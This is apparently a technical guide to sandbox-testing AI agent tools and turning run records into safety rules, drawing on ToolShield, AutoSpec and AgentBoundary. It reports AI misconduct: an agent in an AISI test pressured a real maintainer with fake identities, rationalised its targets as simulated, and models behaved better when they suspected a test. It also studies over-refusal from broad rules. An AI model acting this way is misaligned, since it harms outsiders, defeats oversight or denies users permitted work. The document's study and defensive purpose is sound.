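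Even on the favourable reading, the condition that skipped execution also skipped the step in which the agent summarises each case and reflects on it. A cleaner experiment would have the agent imagine the outcome of every test from the documentation, then summarise and reflect as usual. Any remaining difference would come from running the tool.

There is good reason to expect such a difference for some hazards. An agent can't tell from a one-line description that `move_file` overwrites, for example. But ToolShield's tests are badly suited to uncovering such facts because they are harmful requests. An agent that refuses a request never calls the tool, so a more cautious agent learns less about it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 44% of the benchmark's one-message harmful tasks before it had any rules. ToolShield also gives the agent its growing rule list during testing, so refusals probably become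 more frequent as the tests go on.

Ordinary requests, such as "Move March's report to the archive", don't have this problem because the agent has no reason to refuse them. The harness can also call the function directly, without an agent, which would cover the routine checks for ordinary software faults using almost no compute. Testing the agent's behavior, such as whether it looks at the destination first, requires running the agent.

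### How real use differs from the sandbox

Qi and colleagues warn that agents trained only on recorded data may behave unpredictably if real conditions differ even slightly from those in the records. Rules learned in a sandbox have the same weakness. Testers can look for signs of most differences between the sandbox and real use.

Permissions are usually the first difference between a sandbox and real use. A test account may have full control over dummy folders, while the agent's real account can read the payroll but not the archive. The sandbox can also be stricter. If the test organisation has switched off public links, the agent will conclude that `share_link` is harmless. A tester can list what each account may do and compare the lists before the agent starts. After that, the warning sign is a kind of "permission denied" message that never appeared in testing, or the absence of one that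 always did.

A rule that works in a sandbox can fail when there is much more data. Suppose the agent has learned to list the destination folder before moving a file, to check whether the name is already taken. This works with five dummy files. A real archive may hold 200,000, and a tool may return only the first 1,000 names, so the agent could miss an existing `report.docx`. Suspiciously round counts, "next page" markers and timeouts suggest that the agent is seeing only part of the data.

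Most sandboxes have no other users. In real use, a colleague can save a new `report.docx` in the archive just after the agent has checked that the name is free. A rule to check first can't fully prevent the agent from overwriting that file, so the tool itself has to block overwrites. To find out whether this is a problem in a given folder, the harness can check for files that changed between two of the agent's calls but that the agent didn't touch.

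Some damage appears only after a test has ended. If the agent moves a program's settings file, the program may keep working until it restarts. A nightly job may copy an overwritten file to every branch office. The tester should look for anything that runs on a schedule or reacts to changes, and trigger it by hand before taking the final snapshot. A second snapshot a day later can show delayed damage that wasn't in the first.

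Backups can make mistakes look reversible in a sandbox when they aren't in real use. The harness restores everything after each run, and the test storage may keep old versions of files when the real storage doesn't. The agent might then learn to overwrite files first and restore the earlier version if anyone complains. Any rule that mentions undoing or restoring something is therefore suspect, and can be checked directly by deleting a dummy file from the real system and trying to recover it.

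Finally, the tool can change after testing. The Model Context Protocol's change notices cover only the list of functions, so the code behind an unchanged description can change without warning. The change may be a harmless update or an attack in which a server works safely until users have approved it. The harness can store a fingerprint of every name, description and schema at the time of testing and compare it at each connection. To catch changes in the code, it has to repeat a few tests regularly, such as moving one dummy file onto another. A mismatch means some rules may be out of date and need retiring.

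### When the sandbox is open to the world

A test can also be too close to real use. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems. Staff let the agents use the internet so that they could download software, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

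In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

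No agent broke out of the sandbox, because the connection was open by design. The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic through Tor, an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

In some runs during the incident, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without exceeding its limits. A rule learned from such a run might address a situation that rarely arises in real work, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. One agent left public notes on GitHub with accounts to reuse, and later agents found and used them. Those later runs didn't start from a clean state and weren't independent of the earlier one, which violates an assumption behind the estimates of undiscovered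 hazards.

A sandbox can be connected to the internet without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one case from January 2026, which staff found only in August. Because a prompt can't disconnect a sandbox, someone should try to reach an outside address from inside it before the first test and confirm that the attempt fails.

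AISI now requires a justification for each grant of internet access, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a run. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a stricter approach, in which its own frontier training runs have no live internet access.

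Isolating the file tool sacrifices almost no realism. Three of its functions need no network, and a local web server can stand in for the public one when the agent tests `share_link`. A browser is harder to isolate because the agent needs local copies of websites to visit, and these are a poor sample of the web. For most tools, the loss of realism is worth accepting because the tester can recover some of it later with limited access to real systems.

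### When the agent suspects a test

Agents can work out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one operator and pieced together some of the institute's recent research. A company's test sandbox will usually contain much more obvious clues, such as a payroll with six employees or a request to replace a file's contents with the word TEST.

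An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation was a cause. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed the July incident, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness explains the improvement. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

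An agent that learns from its own failures will miss rules if it behaves better in the sandbox than in real use. Suppose it would mishandle a certain request 40% of the time at work, but in the sandbox it suspects it is being tested in 70% of runs and never fails in those. Its failure rate in the sandbox is then 12%, and the chance of seeing at least one failure in five independent runs falls from 92% to 47%.

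More runs of a well-behaved agent may not help at all. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) includes a simulated file system with two routes to harm, one of which starts with changing permissions in a protected folder before getting confirmation. The hazards never appear in the logs of 4,000 runs by a competent agent that takes neither route. ToolShield reduces this problem by learning from refusals as well as failures, but it has neither to learn from when an agent quietly takes extra care because it suspects a test.

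Suspecting a test can also make an agent behave worse. During the July incident, the agent reasoned that GitHub was "genuinely real", according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, yet it apparently concluded that the developers it was targeting were part of the exercise. Testers might want to discard such a run because the agent seemed to think it was playing a game.

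In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often called its targets simulated and justified this with invalid arguments. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers produced similar results. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester should therefore keep failures in which the agent calls the situation simulated, and be slower to trust clean runs.

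The agent's excuse can also distort the wording of a rule. If the agent summarises its own run, it may conclude that its mistake was taking real people for simulated ones, and write "never deceive real people". That rule fails whenever the agent misjudges who is real. A rule such as "never create an account to influence a reviewer" avoids this problem because it applies whether or not the agent thinks the reviewer is real.

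VERA's records leave out the agent's reasoning because most agent software doesn't expose it. The harness should save the reasoning when it is available, since that is where the agent is most likely to mention that it may be in a test. The tester can then compare failure rates between runs where the agent mentions a test and runs where it doesn't. An agent may also suspect a test without mentioning it, so it helps to run the same task both in an obviously artificial setting and in one with realistic names, dates and clutter. If the failure rate changes, the artificial runs are a poor guide to how the agent behaves in real work.

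### From the sandbox to real work

Since no sandbox removes all of these differences, the safest course is to give the agent access to real systems in stages.

After the sandbox, the agent can work on real data without changing it. With the file tool, it would read the real inbox and archive folders and propose moves, which the harness would log but not carry out. Someone would then check the proposals against the folders. If every department calls its monthly report `report.docx`, they would find within a day that almost every move conflicts with an existing file of the same name. The method works less well for long tasks, because the folders no longer match what the agent expects after the first move that isn't carried out.

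Reading real data can bring secrets and hostile instructions into the agent's context, so `share_link` and any other way to send information out should stay off at this stage. The harness should enforce this through the account's permissions, not a rule in the prompt. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool the least access it needs and restricting its passwords and keys in the same way.

Next, the agent gets limited permission to act. It might be given one real folder, with a daily cap on moves, a backup that someone has tested by restoring from it, and a person who approves any move onto an existing path. The harness keeps taking and comparing snapshots, as it did in the sandbox.

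This stage should last longer when an accident could do more damage. As with hazards in testing, ruling out an accident rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 accident-free moves, provided later moves resemble them, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. That may be excessive for meeting notes and too little for a finance folder, where one lost ledger could cost more than the agent saves in a year. The count starts again each time the agent's permissions widen, because safe moves in one folder are weak evidence about another. If the tool's fingerprint changes during this stage, the affected functions go back to the sandbox.

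## Turning run records into rules

An agent can't carry all of its run records into later tasks. In Li and colleagues' study of ToolShield, Claude Sonnet 4.5 condensed the records of its 193 tests into a rule list of about 6,400 tokens, or roughly ten pages. Whatever the list leaves out has no effect on the agent's later work. Across the six models, turning records into rules accounted for 30.7% of the cost.

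### From a run to a lesson

After each test, ToolShield has the agent summarise the run under four headings. "Intent" covers what the task asked for and what damage it would do. "Behaviour" records whether the agent refused, attempted or completed the task, and why. "Harm signals" lists any signs that the request was harmful and whether the agent noticed them at the time. "Outcome" gives the result and whether it was safe.

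The agent uses a second prompt to turn the summary into a lesson. It decides whether the harm lay in the operation, the content or both, and looks for a general pattern that would help it recognise similar requests. It compares this pattern with the existing rules, then adds a rule, updates one, or does nothing if the pattern is already covered or too specific to reuse. The prompt includes instructions to keep rules general, concise and phrased as commands.

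In the invented attack, an employee has the agent create a blank `ledger.xlsx` and then move it over the real one. The summary would list the intent as destroying the ledger, the behaviour as completing both steps, and the missed signals as a blank file with an important name and a destination that already held the ledger. One of Claude's published rules for the file tool would fit this case, since it has the agent refuse to "overwrite existing data files with empty or minimal content" without confirmation and a backup.

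Correct refusals go through the same two prompts. An agent might refuse to blank the ledger when asked in one message but do it when the request is split across two. The record of the refusal shows which signs revealed that the request was unsafe, and a rule based on those signs may help the agent notice them in the split version.

The procedure works badly for accidents. If the agent overwrites February's report by mistake while archiving March's, the summary will probably list a harmless intent, a completed task, no harm signals and a safe outcome, so the agent has nothing to base a rule on.

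The published rules reflect this focus on harmful requests. Of the 68 rules Li and colleagues print, 66 begin with "Refuse", and the other two tell the agent to stand by a refusal when the user pushes back. But February's report needed a procedure for moving files safely. A simple fix would be to add the question "What changed that nobody asked for?" to the summary and have the harness answer it by comparing snapshots from before and after the run.

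### What "skip" does

The paper is inconsistent about what happens when the list already covers a lesson. In the main text, the agent skips the lesson and leaves the list unchanged. In the pseudocode, "skip" deletes the existing rule the lesson refers to, and a separate action, "none", leaves the list unchanged. The prompt includes only "add", "update" and "none". The pseudocode's "skip" is probably a mislabelled delete operation, since the accompanying text mentions removing rules.

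Someone rebuilding ToolShield from the paper could easily combine the main text's instruction to skip lessons the agent already has with the pseudocode, in which "skip" means delete. The first test that revealed the overwriting would then add a rule, the second would delete it, and the third would add it again. The agent would end up with the rule only if the number of such tests was odd.

If the rebuilt version has no delete operation, a mistaken rule stays until an update happens to correct it. The safest choice is two separate actions with clear names, such as "keep" and "delete". Processing the same run record twice is a quick way to check that the second pass doesn't remove the rule.

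Updating a rule can also lose information. An agent that rewrites a rule after a new incident may drop an exception that an earlier run had justified. Storing each version of a rule with the runs that led to it makes such losses easy to find and reverse.

### Four ways to write the same rule

Suppose the tests show that `move_file` overwrites files. The owner wants the agent to ask before replacing anything, except in `exports/nightly`, where each night's export should replace the previous one.

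The simplest form is a sentence in the prompt:

> Before calling `move_file`, check whether the destination already holds a file. If it does, ask the user before moving anything. In `exports/nightly`, replacing the old file is fine.

ToolShield writes its rules from run records. Its released software package includes ready-made lists of rules from six models for five tools, and adds them as plain text to a file the agent reads. It can also generate a list without installing it, so someone can review it first.

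A structured record splits the rule into fields. SHE, the system by Qu and colleagues that learns from repeated attempts at a fixed set of tasks, stores its rules in this form. Its main fields, filled in for the file tool, might look like this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A call to `move_file` with a destination that already holds a file |
| Harmful pattern | The old file disappears although nobody asked to delete it |
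| Action | Ask the user before moving anything |
| Benign exemption | Destinations in `exports/nightly` |
| Priority | Above any rule about finishing tasks without interruptions |
| Supporting runs | The test that moved March's report onto February's |

The rule can also be a logical condition, built from facts that are either true or false at each step. Here it is in the notation that Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced in *AgentSpec* (2025):

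```
rule @ask_before_overwrite
trigger
    move_file
check
    destination_exists
    !in_nightly_exports
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The rule takes effect when the agent is about to call `move_file` and every line under `check` is true. Each of those lines refers to a predicate, a small program that tests whether one condition holds.

Finally, the whole rule can be executable code:

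```python
def check_move(destination, files):
    if destination.startswith("exports/nightly/"):
        return "allow"
    if files.exists(destination):
        return "ask"
    return "allow"
```

This function has a security hole. The path `exports/nightly/../../finance/ledger.xlsx` begins with the exempt folder, but each `..` goes up one level, so the path leads to the finance folder. The function allows the move, and the ledger is lost. Working out the real path before checking it fixes this. Such mistakes are common in generated code. Yang and colleagues found vulnerabilities in over 20% of the checking programs that EVOLVE first produced.

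| Form | What it can express | Who can read it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Almost anything, including matters of judgement | Anyone | The model overlooks it, misreads it or reasons its way around it |
| Structured record | Much the same, with explicit exemptions and priorities | Anyone, with a little patience | Someone leaves a field vague or an exemption incomplete |
| Logical condition | Only combinations of the available predicates | Anyone who knows what each predicate checks | No predicate covers the relevant fact, or a predicate gives the wrong answer |
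| Code | Anything a program can compute, such as whether two files have the same contents | Programmers | A bug lets harm through or blocks safe work every time |

The benign exemption is the most useful field in the structured record because it makes the agent consider which ordinary work the rule might disrupt. In one of SHE's test runs, a user asked the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. The agent searched for apps and tried to install one, but a general policy blocked the installation. SHE then learned a rule that blocks installing apps but exempts recommending and comparing them.

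That exemption preserves some of the agent's usefulness, but the user had asked for a download. Qu and colleagues treat installation as something the user should do, but someone who wants an agent to manage their phone would find the refusal needless. The training tasks determined how the agent handles installation, and another owner might choose differently. Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the list for similar choices, because the code Qu and colleagues released includes SHE's starting rules but not the ones it learned. In the code's instructions, they recommend reviewing generated policies before using them.

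For the file tool, a condition or a short program works better, because software can reliably check whether a file exists. A sentence is better when the rule depends on meaning. For example, one of Claude's rules warns against edits that mix gratitude with threats in the same letter, which no simple predicate could detect. An owner can also keep a structured record as the master copy and derive the sentence or the code from it, so a reviewer who can't read Python can still see what the program is supposed to do.

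### AutoSpec: learning conditions from labelled runs

*AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises logical conditions automatically. It starts with rules that experts wrote in AgentSpec's notation, runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe, and a library of 16 to 24 predicates for each kind of work. The expert rules contain useful knowledge, but they go out of date as models, tools and tasks change. Users supply new labels whenever they approve or reject an agent's action.

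The file tool shows how the revision works. Suppose an expert's original rule has the agent ask before every move, and people have labelled four runs:

| Run | Destination exists | In `exports/nightly` | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| March's report moves onto February's | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| A blank file moves onto the ledger | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| Meeting notes move to an unused path | No | No | Safe |
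| Today's export replaces yesterday's | Yes | Yes | Safe |

The original rule catches both unsafe runs but also raises two false alarms. Requiring the destination to exist removes the alarm for the meeting notes. Adding an exception for `exports/nightly` removes the other and produces the condition given earlier.

AutoSpec can edit a rule by adding a requirement, adding an exception, dropping a requirement that makes the rule too narrow, or adding a separate branch for a danger that the rules miss. In one of the paper's examples, it adds an exception for temporary files to a rule against destructive commands, then adds a branch for a Python function that deletes whole folders.

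The hard part is choosing which predicates to use. A condition can require each predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, so 24 predicates allow 3^24 conditions, or about 280 billion. AutoSpec narrows the search with inductive logic programming (ILP), a method that learns logical conditions from positive and negative examples. The positive examples are unsafe runs that the current rules missed, and the negative examples are safe runs that they flagged. A program called ILASP looks for the simplest combination of predicates that holds in every positive example and no negative one.

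AutoSpec uses ILASP's answer only as a hint about which predicates matter. It builds candidate edits from those predicates, sometimes combining several, and scores each candidate on all the labelled runs. The main score is F1, which is high when alarms are accurate and misses are few. AutoSpec breaks ties by choosing the candidate with fewer false alarms, then fewer unresolved mistakes, then fewer rules. If the best candidate improves the score, AutoSpec keeps it and starts another round with the remaining mistakes; otherwise it stops.

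The researchers tested AutoSpec on 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of simulated household robots. The main comparison gave these results:

| Runs | Rules | Alarms that were right | Unsafe runs caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert | 54% | 97% | 0.70 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 96% | 100% | 0.98 |
| Robots | Expert | 100% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Robots | AutoSpec | 92% | 94% | 0.93 |

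The experts' code rules raised 31 false alarms, which AutoSpec cut to 2. Their robot rules had the opposite fault of missing unsafe runs. AutoSpec cut the misses from 35 to 3, but this introduced 4 false alarms.

These figures are probably too favourable. The paper presents them as results on runs that AutoSpec hadn't learned from, but the robot results cover all 52 unsafe runs in the data, which would leave no unsafe runs to learn from. The code results imply 38 unsafe runs in the test of the expert rules and 48 in the test of AutoSpec. AutoSpec's two F1 scores also match those the paper reports elsewhere for the runs used in learning.

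In a separate, more convincing experiment, AutoSpec learned from 70% of the runs and was scored on the other 30%, where it reached an F1 of 0.96 for code and 0.84 for robots. For robots, one alarm in five was false, and the rules missed about one unsafe run in nine. The paper doesn't give the expert rules' scores on the same 30%, but their overall scores were much lower, at 0.70 for code and 0.49 for robots, so AutoSpec very likely improved them. The code result may still overstate AutoSpec's accuracy, because the researchers had a model write safe examples that avoided triggering the security predicates.

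ILP seems to account for much of the improvement. For code, the researchers started from a nearly empty rule, and AutoSpec reached an F1 of 0.98 with ILP and 0.20 when it ranked predicates by simple statistics instead. For robots, they started from the expert rules, and the scores were 0.93 with ILP and 0.76 with simple statistics. AutoSpec was scored on the same runs it learned from, so the differences between the two methods are more informative than the scores themselves. The search took 20 seconds or less on a laptop.

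It's less clear that learned rules are more accurate than asking a language model. A model that saw five safe and five unsafe examples scored 0.81 for code and 0.88 for robots. The robot score is higher than AutoSpec's 0.84 on unseen runs, although the two tests used different runs.

However, AutoSpec's rules are easier to change. Someone who dislikes a learned rule can delete one exception and know exactly what will change. Ten practitioners rated the rules and the model's explanations on a five-point scale. For ease of modification, the rules averaged 4.83 and the explanations 2.73. The averages for ease of understanding were closer, at 4.97 and 3.45.

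AutoSpec can't invent predicates, so if the library lacked `destination_exists`, no number of labelled runs would produce the right rule for `move_file`. Mistakes that remain after the last round do show where the library needs another predicate. AutoSpec also can't change which tool a rule applies to, so it could never extend a rule for `move_file` to cover `write_file`.

Sequences are even harder to handle because each rule checks one step at a time. In the paper's example of a learned rule against data theft, the agent reads a password file at one step and contacts an outside server at another. The paper's definition requires both facts to hold at the same step, so the rule would miss the theft unless one of the predicates tracked earlier steps.

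A new tool usually comes without expert rules, labelled runs or suitable predicates. Sandbox tests could supply the runs, snapshot comparisons could supply many of the labels, and a language model could write the first rules and predicates. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules for code agents after seeing 75 examples, and these rules caught 87% of the risky cases it hadn't seen. Since all the test cases were risky, the experiment didn't measure how much safe code the rules would have blocked.

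### How general a rule should be

A rule against one command misses other ways of causing the same harm, and a rule against "suspicious sequences" interferes with ordinary work. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 file moves a month. Of these, 968 go to unused paths, 30 are nightly exports that should replace the previous file, and two would destroy February's report and the ledger.

| Rule | Questions to the user each month | Losses prevented |
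|---|---|---|
| Ask before replacing `archive/report.docx` | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Ask before replacing any file outside `exports/nightly` | 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Ask before replacing any file | 32 | 2 of 2 |
| Ask before every move | 1,000 | 2 of 2, if the user still reads the questions |
| Ask before any suspicious sequence of moves | Impossible to predict | Impossible to predict |

Claude's published rules include examples of both problems. One terminal rule requires the agent to refuse to "forcefully terminate processes using SIGKILL (signal 9)", because SIGKILL stops a program immediately, which can corrupt data. The rule doesn't cover cutting the machine's power, which could do the same damage. A rule for the file tool is much broader: "Refuse to move or relocate critical files away from their expected paths". Archiving a finished report could break this rule, depending on what the agent considers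 critical.

A narrowly worded rule can still raise many false alarms. The terminal rule names a single command, but it covers plenty of ordinary work because programmers often use SIGKILL to stop frozen programs. Another rule warns against creating folders with names such as `exfil`, `staging` and `dump`, which might hold stolen data. A thief can avoid this rule by choosing another name, and it also flags ordinary work, since software teams routinely use "staging" for a test version of a website and "dump" for a copy of a database.

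At least a dozen of the 68 rules rely on telltale names like these. The names probably come from the tests, where a model trying to write an obviously harmful task might well call a folder `exfil`. Realistic names in the sandbox would force the agent to look for evidence in what the files contain and where they go.

Broad rules can look more effective than they are. In one of Li and colleagues' case studies, Qwen3-Coder had a rule against tasks that "escalate from file creation or content preparation to forum posting", whatever the content. Taken literally, the rule would block a request to draft and publish an announcement. The agent refused to post a botnet tutorial, but it cited the illegal content as its reason, so it might have refused without the rule.

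Another case study compares Gemini 3 Flash using its own eight narrow rules with the same model using more than 22 broader ones from Claude. Gemini created a project with an offensive title under its own rules and refused to under Claude's. But the successful attack hid the title in a script, while the refused request stated it openly, so the difference could have come from the rules, the requests or both.

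Li and colleagues found no needless refusals in their checks, which suggests that models interpret broadly worded rules with some common sense. A program can't do this. Code that blocked every move of a file marked "critical" would block even a move the owner had just requested, so a rule needs more precise wording before anyone turns it into code.

A rule usually works best when it names the effect that the owner wants to prevent, rather than a particular tool. "Don't replace a file unless the user wants the old version gone" covers `move_file`, `write_file` and tools the agent hasn't encountered yet. But the agent can follow this rule only if it knows which functions replace files, so the list also needs to include the fact that `move_file` overwrites without warning. ToolShield's prompt could lead the agent to discard that fact, because it includes an instruction to do nothing with patterns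 that don't generalise.

An agent can't learn where a rule should stop from records of harmful requests alone. If every test that involves moving a file is an attack, "refuse all moves" fits the evidence. To learn the exception for `exports/nightly`, the agent needs a record in which replacing a file was correct. Each harmful test should have a harmless counterpart that is as similar as possible, such as the same move in a folder where the owner wants the old file replaced.

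## Finding bad rules before they are used

ToolShield's agent follows each new rule from the next test onward, so a bad rule can distort the remaining tests as well as later work. A rule list can go wrong in four ways, and each needs its own check.

| Fault | Example with the file tool | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is missing | Nothing in the list mentions overwriting | Run harmful tests that played no part in writing the rules |
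| A rule is too broad | "Ask before every move" | Run legitimate tasks that resemble the harmful ones |
| A rule is false about the tool | "`move_file` fails if the destination exists" | Call the function and look at the result |
| A rule's code is unsafe | A guard that allows `exports/nightly/../../finance/ledger.xlsx` | Review the code and run it on awkward inputs |

Checking rules requires both harmful and legitimate test cases, because an agent that refuses everything passes all the harmful ones, and an agent with no rules may pass all the legitimate ones.

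### Repairing "never move files"

Suppose an agent has tested the invented file tool, seen February's report disappear, and drafted this rule:

> Never move files, because a move can't be undone.

The draft would have saved both February's report and the ledger. But an agent still trying to archive March's report can read it and then call `write_file` on February's, with the option to replace the old contents. This destroys February's report without moving any file, so the list needs a general rule about replacing files.

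The draft also blocks far too much. In the example month of 1,000 moves, it would stop 998 legitimate ones to prevent two losses.

The stated reason is partly false. A tester can move a dummy file to an unused path, move it back and compare fingerprints. They match, so that move was reversible. If the tester repeats this with an occupied destination, the older file is gone for good. A better version would be:

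> `move_file` overwrites any file at the destination without warning. Before moving a file, check whether the destination is taken. If it is, ask the user before going ahead. Also ask before using `write_file` to replace a file that the user hasn't asked you to change. In `exports/nightly`, replacing the old file is fine.

The owner may want a guard to enforce the part about moves. The guard has to work out the real path first, to close the hole with `..` in the earlier code. It also needs a safe answer for when something breaks. If the file server is slow and the lookup fails, some harnesses might treat the crashed guard as permission to go ahead. This version asks the user instead:

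```python
def check_move(destination, files):
    try:
        path = files.real_path(destination)
        if path.startswith("exports/nightly/"):
            return "allow"
        return "ask" if files.exists(path) else "allow"
    except Exception:
        return "ask"
```

The repaired rule should go through every check again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Here the exemption lets someone replace tonight's export with a blank file without confirmation. The owner could accept that risk or limit the exemption to replacement files that aren't empty.

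### Hazards that no rule covers

In the AWS credentials case from Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the script when it had Gemini 3 Flash's rules, which covered file deletion, directory structures, system settings and attempts to get around logins, but not credentials. With its own rules, it recognised the prefix that marks an Amazon key and refused. Li and colleagues say the rules were the only difference between the two runs, but they report only one run with each set of rules.

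Claude's own rules, at least those the paper quotes for this case, don't exactly match the request. One covers moving credentials into folders meant for stolen data, and another covers malicious scripts that a user assembles over several messages. Someone reading the list might well have decided that no rule covered a script that writes keys to a file, yet the agent applied the list anyway. Reading a list is therefore a poor way to find what it is missing, so the tester has to run the agent with the list in place.

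The matching case, in which Gemini 3 Flash refused to create a project with an offensive title only under Claude's rules, is much weaker evidence because one request hid the title in a script and the other stated it openly. A proper comparison would test each form of the request under each rule list several times. If Gemini refused the open request under both lists, the refusal couldn't be credited to Claude's rules.

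Tests for missing rules should come from someone other than the agent that wrote the rules. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a security system built on fixed logical rules, points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. It recommends test scenarios written by independent authors, along with mutation tests, in which a tester alters a rule and reruns the tests. If deleting the rule about overwriting files changes no result, either the agent avoided overwriting files without it or no test involves putting a file where one already exists.

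Comparing lists from two models is an easy way to get ideas for such tests. Any rule in one list that has no counterpart in the other is a candidate for a test. For example, anyone about to use Gemini's list would have thought to run a test with credentials after comparing it with Claude's.

When rules are logical conditions, a program can check them for gaps without running the agent. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reduces each tool call to a fixed set of facts, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. It then uses Z3, a program that can search all combinations of those facts, to look for one that the rules allow but a stated safety requirement forbids.

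For the file tool, the facts could be which function the agent is calling, whether the destination exists, whether it is in `exports/nightly`, and whether the user has agreed. The requirement could be that the agent replaces nothing outside that folder without the user's agreement. If the rules cover only `move_file`, the search would return a call to `write_file` with an existing destination and no agreement. ActGov revises the rules each time it finds such a call and searches again until it finds none. Administrators then confirm the rules before use.

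This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the facts someone has listed. If nobody had listed "the destination exists" as a fact, the search could not have found the overwriting. ActGov partly compensates by also learning from failed runs, which can reveal missing rules, and from harmless runs, which can reveal rules that block too much.

### Rules that block ordinary work

Li and colleagues ran two checks for needless refusals, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the agent attempted 170 ordinary tasks with and without its rules and refused none. It completed 95.3% of the tasks without the rules and 94.1% with them. The researchers attributed this two-task difference to chance.

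Zero refusals in a sample doesn't show that the true rate is zero. The earlier formula for missed hazards, (1 − p)^n, also gives the chance of seeing no refusals in n tasks when the true rate is p. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 170 tasks, this comes to about 1.7%. An agent that handles 1,000 similar tasks a month could therefore refuse up to 17 of them without contradicting the test. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the sample, which the paper describes as general, and most general tasks involve nothing close to what a safety rule restricts.

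In the second check, a language model read the rules and wrote legitimate tasks that the rules might wrongly block. For example, one rule requires the agent to refuse edits that replace every value of some type with a single constant, because this destroys information. But a company may make such an edit to anonymise the IP addresses in its records. The agent completed all ten tasks, both with and without the rules. By the same formula, ten successes are consistent with a true refusal rate of up to 26%.

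The ten tasks also left out some of the rules most likely to cause problems. Nine of the tasks target rules among the 68 that Li and colleagues print, so 59 printed rules have no edge case. These include the rules against moving "critical" files, creating a folder called `staging`, and stopping a frozen program with SIGKILL, any of which an office worker or programmer could run into in an ordinary week.

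A stronger check would include many legitimate tasks that look dangerous, each paired with a harmful task that looks routine. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, built 1,000 sets of four tasks this way. Within each set, the tasks share the same topic, tools and general workflow, and differ in how risky they look and whether the action is actually permitted. For the file tool, a set might look like this:

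| | Permitted | Not permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Looks routine | Move the meeting notes to an unused path in the archive | Move `q3.xlsx` to the finance folder, where the only copy of the third-quarter accounts has the same name |
| Looks risky | Replace `ledger.xlsx` with a blank file, when a note from the finance director approves it and a backup exists | Blank the ledger so that the auditors find nothing |

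The agent can't sort these by the wording of the request. It has to look in the finance folder and find the director's note.

Even without self-written rules, current models do badly on permitted tasks that look risky. GPT-5.5 was safe on 99.5% of the harmful tasks that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of the legitimate tasks that looked risky. Lack of skill could explain some of those failures, but probably not most, because Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the same kind of task while an uncensored version of it completed 90.2%. However, the uncensored version was safe on only 66.4% of the harmful tasks that looked routine, compared with 97.4% for the original.

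Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.5's 99.5% on safety and completed 58.7% of the legitimate tasks that looked risky, more than GPT-5.5 did. A language model simulated the tools in all of these tests, so the rates could differ with real tools.

A model may fail many such tasks even without the rules, so a tester should run each one with and without the rule list and count the tasks that the agent refuses only when it has the rules. If the agent completes 300 of them without the list and still completes all 300 with it, the rate of needless refusals on similar tasks is probably below 1%.

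The scoring should also distinguish needless refusals from justified ones, since a refusal may be correct when the agent lacks an approval that the owner requires. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with tools, uses a judge model to do this when fixed checks of policy and permissions can't tell them apart. ToolShield's judge sorts runs only into completed, refused and failed, so an agent that interrupts the user ten times before finishing a simple job would count as a success. The tester should therefore count questions too.

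### What GPT-5's rules got wrong

ToolShield's agent writes rules from its own test runs. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested rules that a model wrote from a few examples. AIR is a system for dealing with damage an agent has already caused. Each rule names the tool call that should prompt a check, describes in ordinary language what counts as an incident, and gives a remedy. After an incident, the agent also writes a second kind of rule to block similar plans in future.

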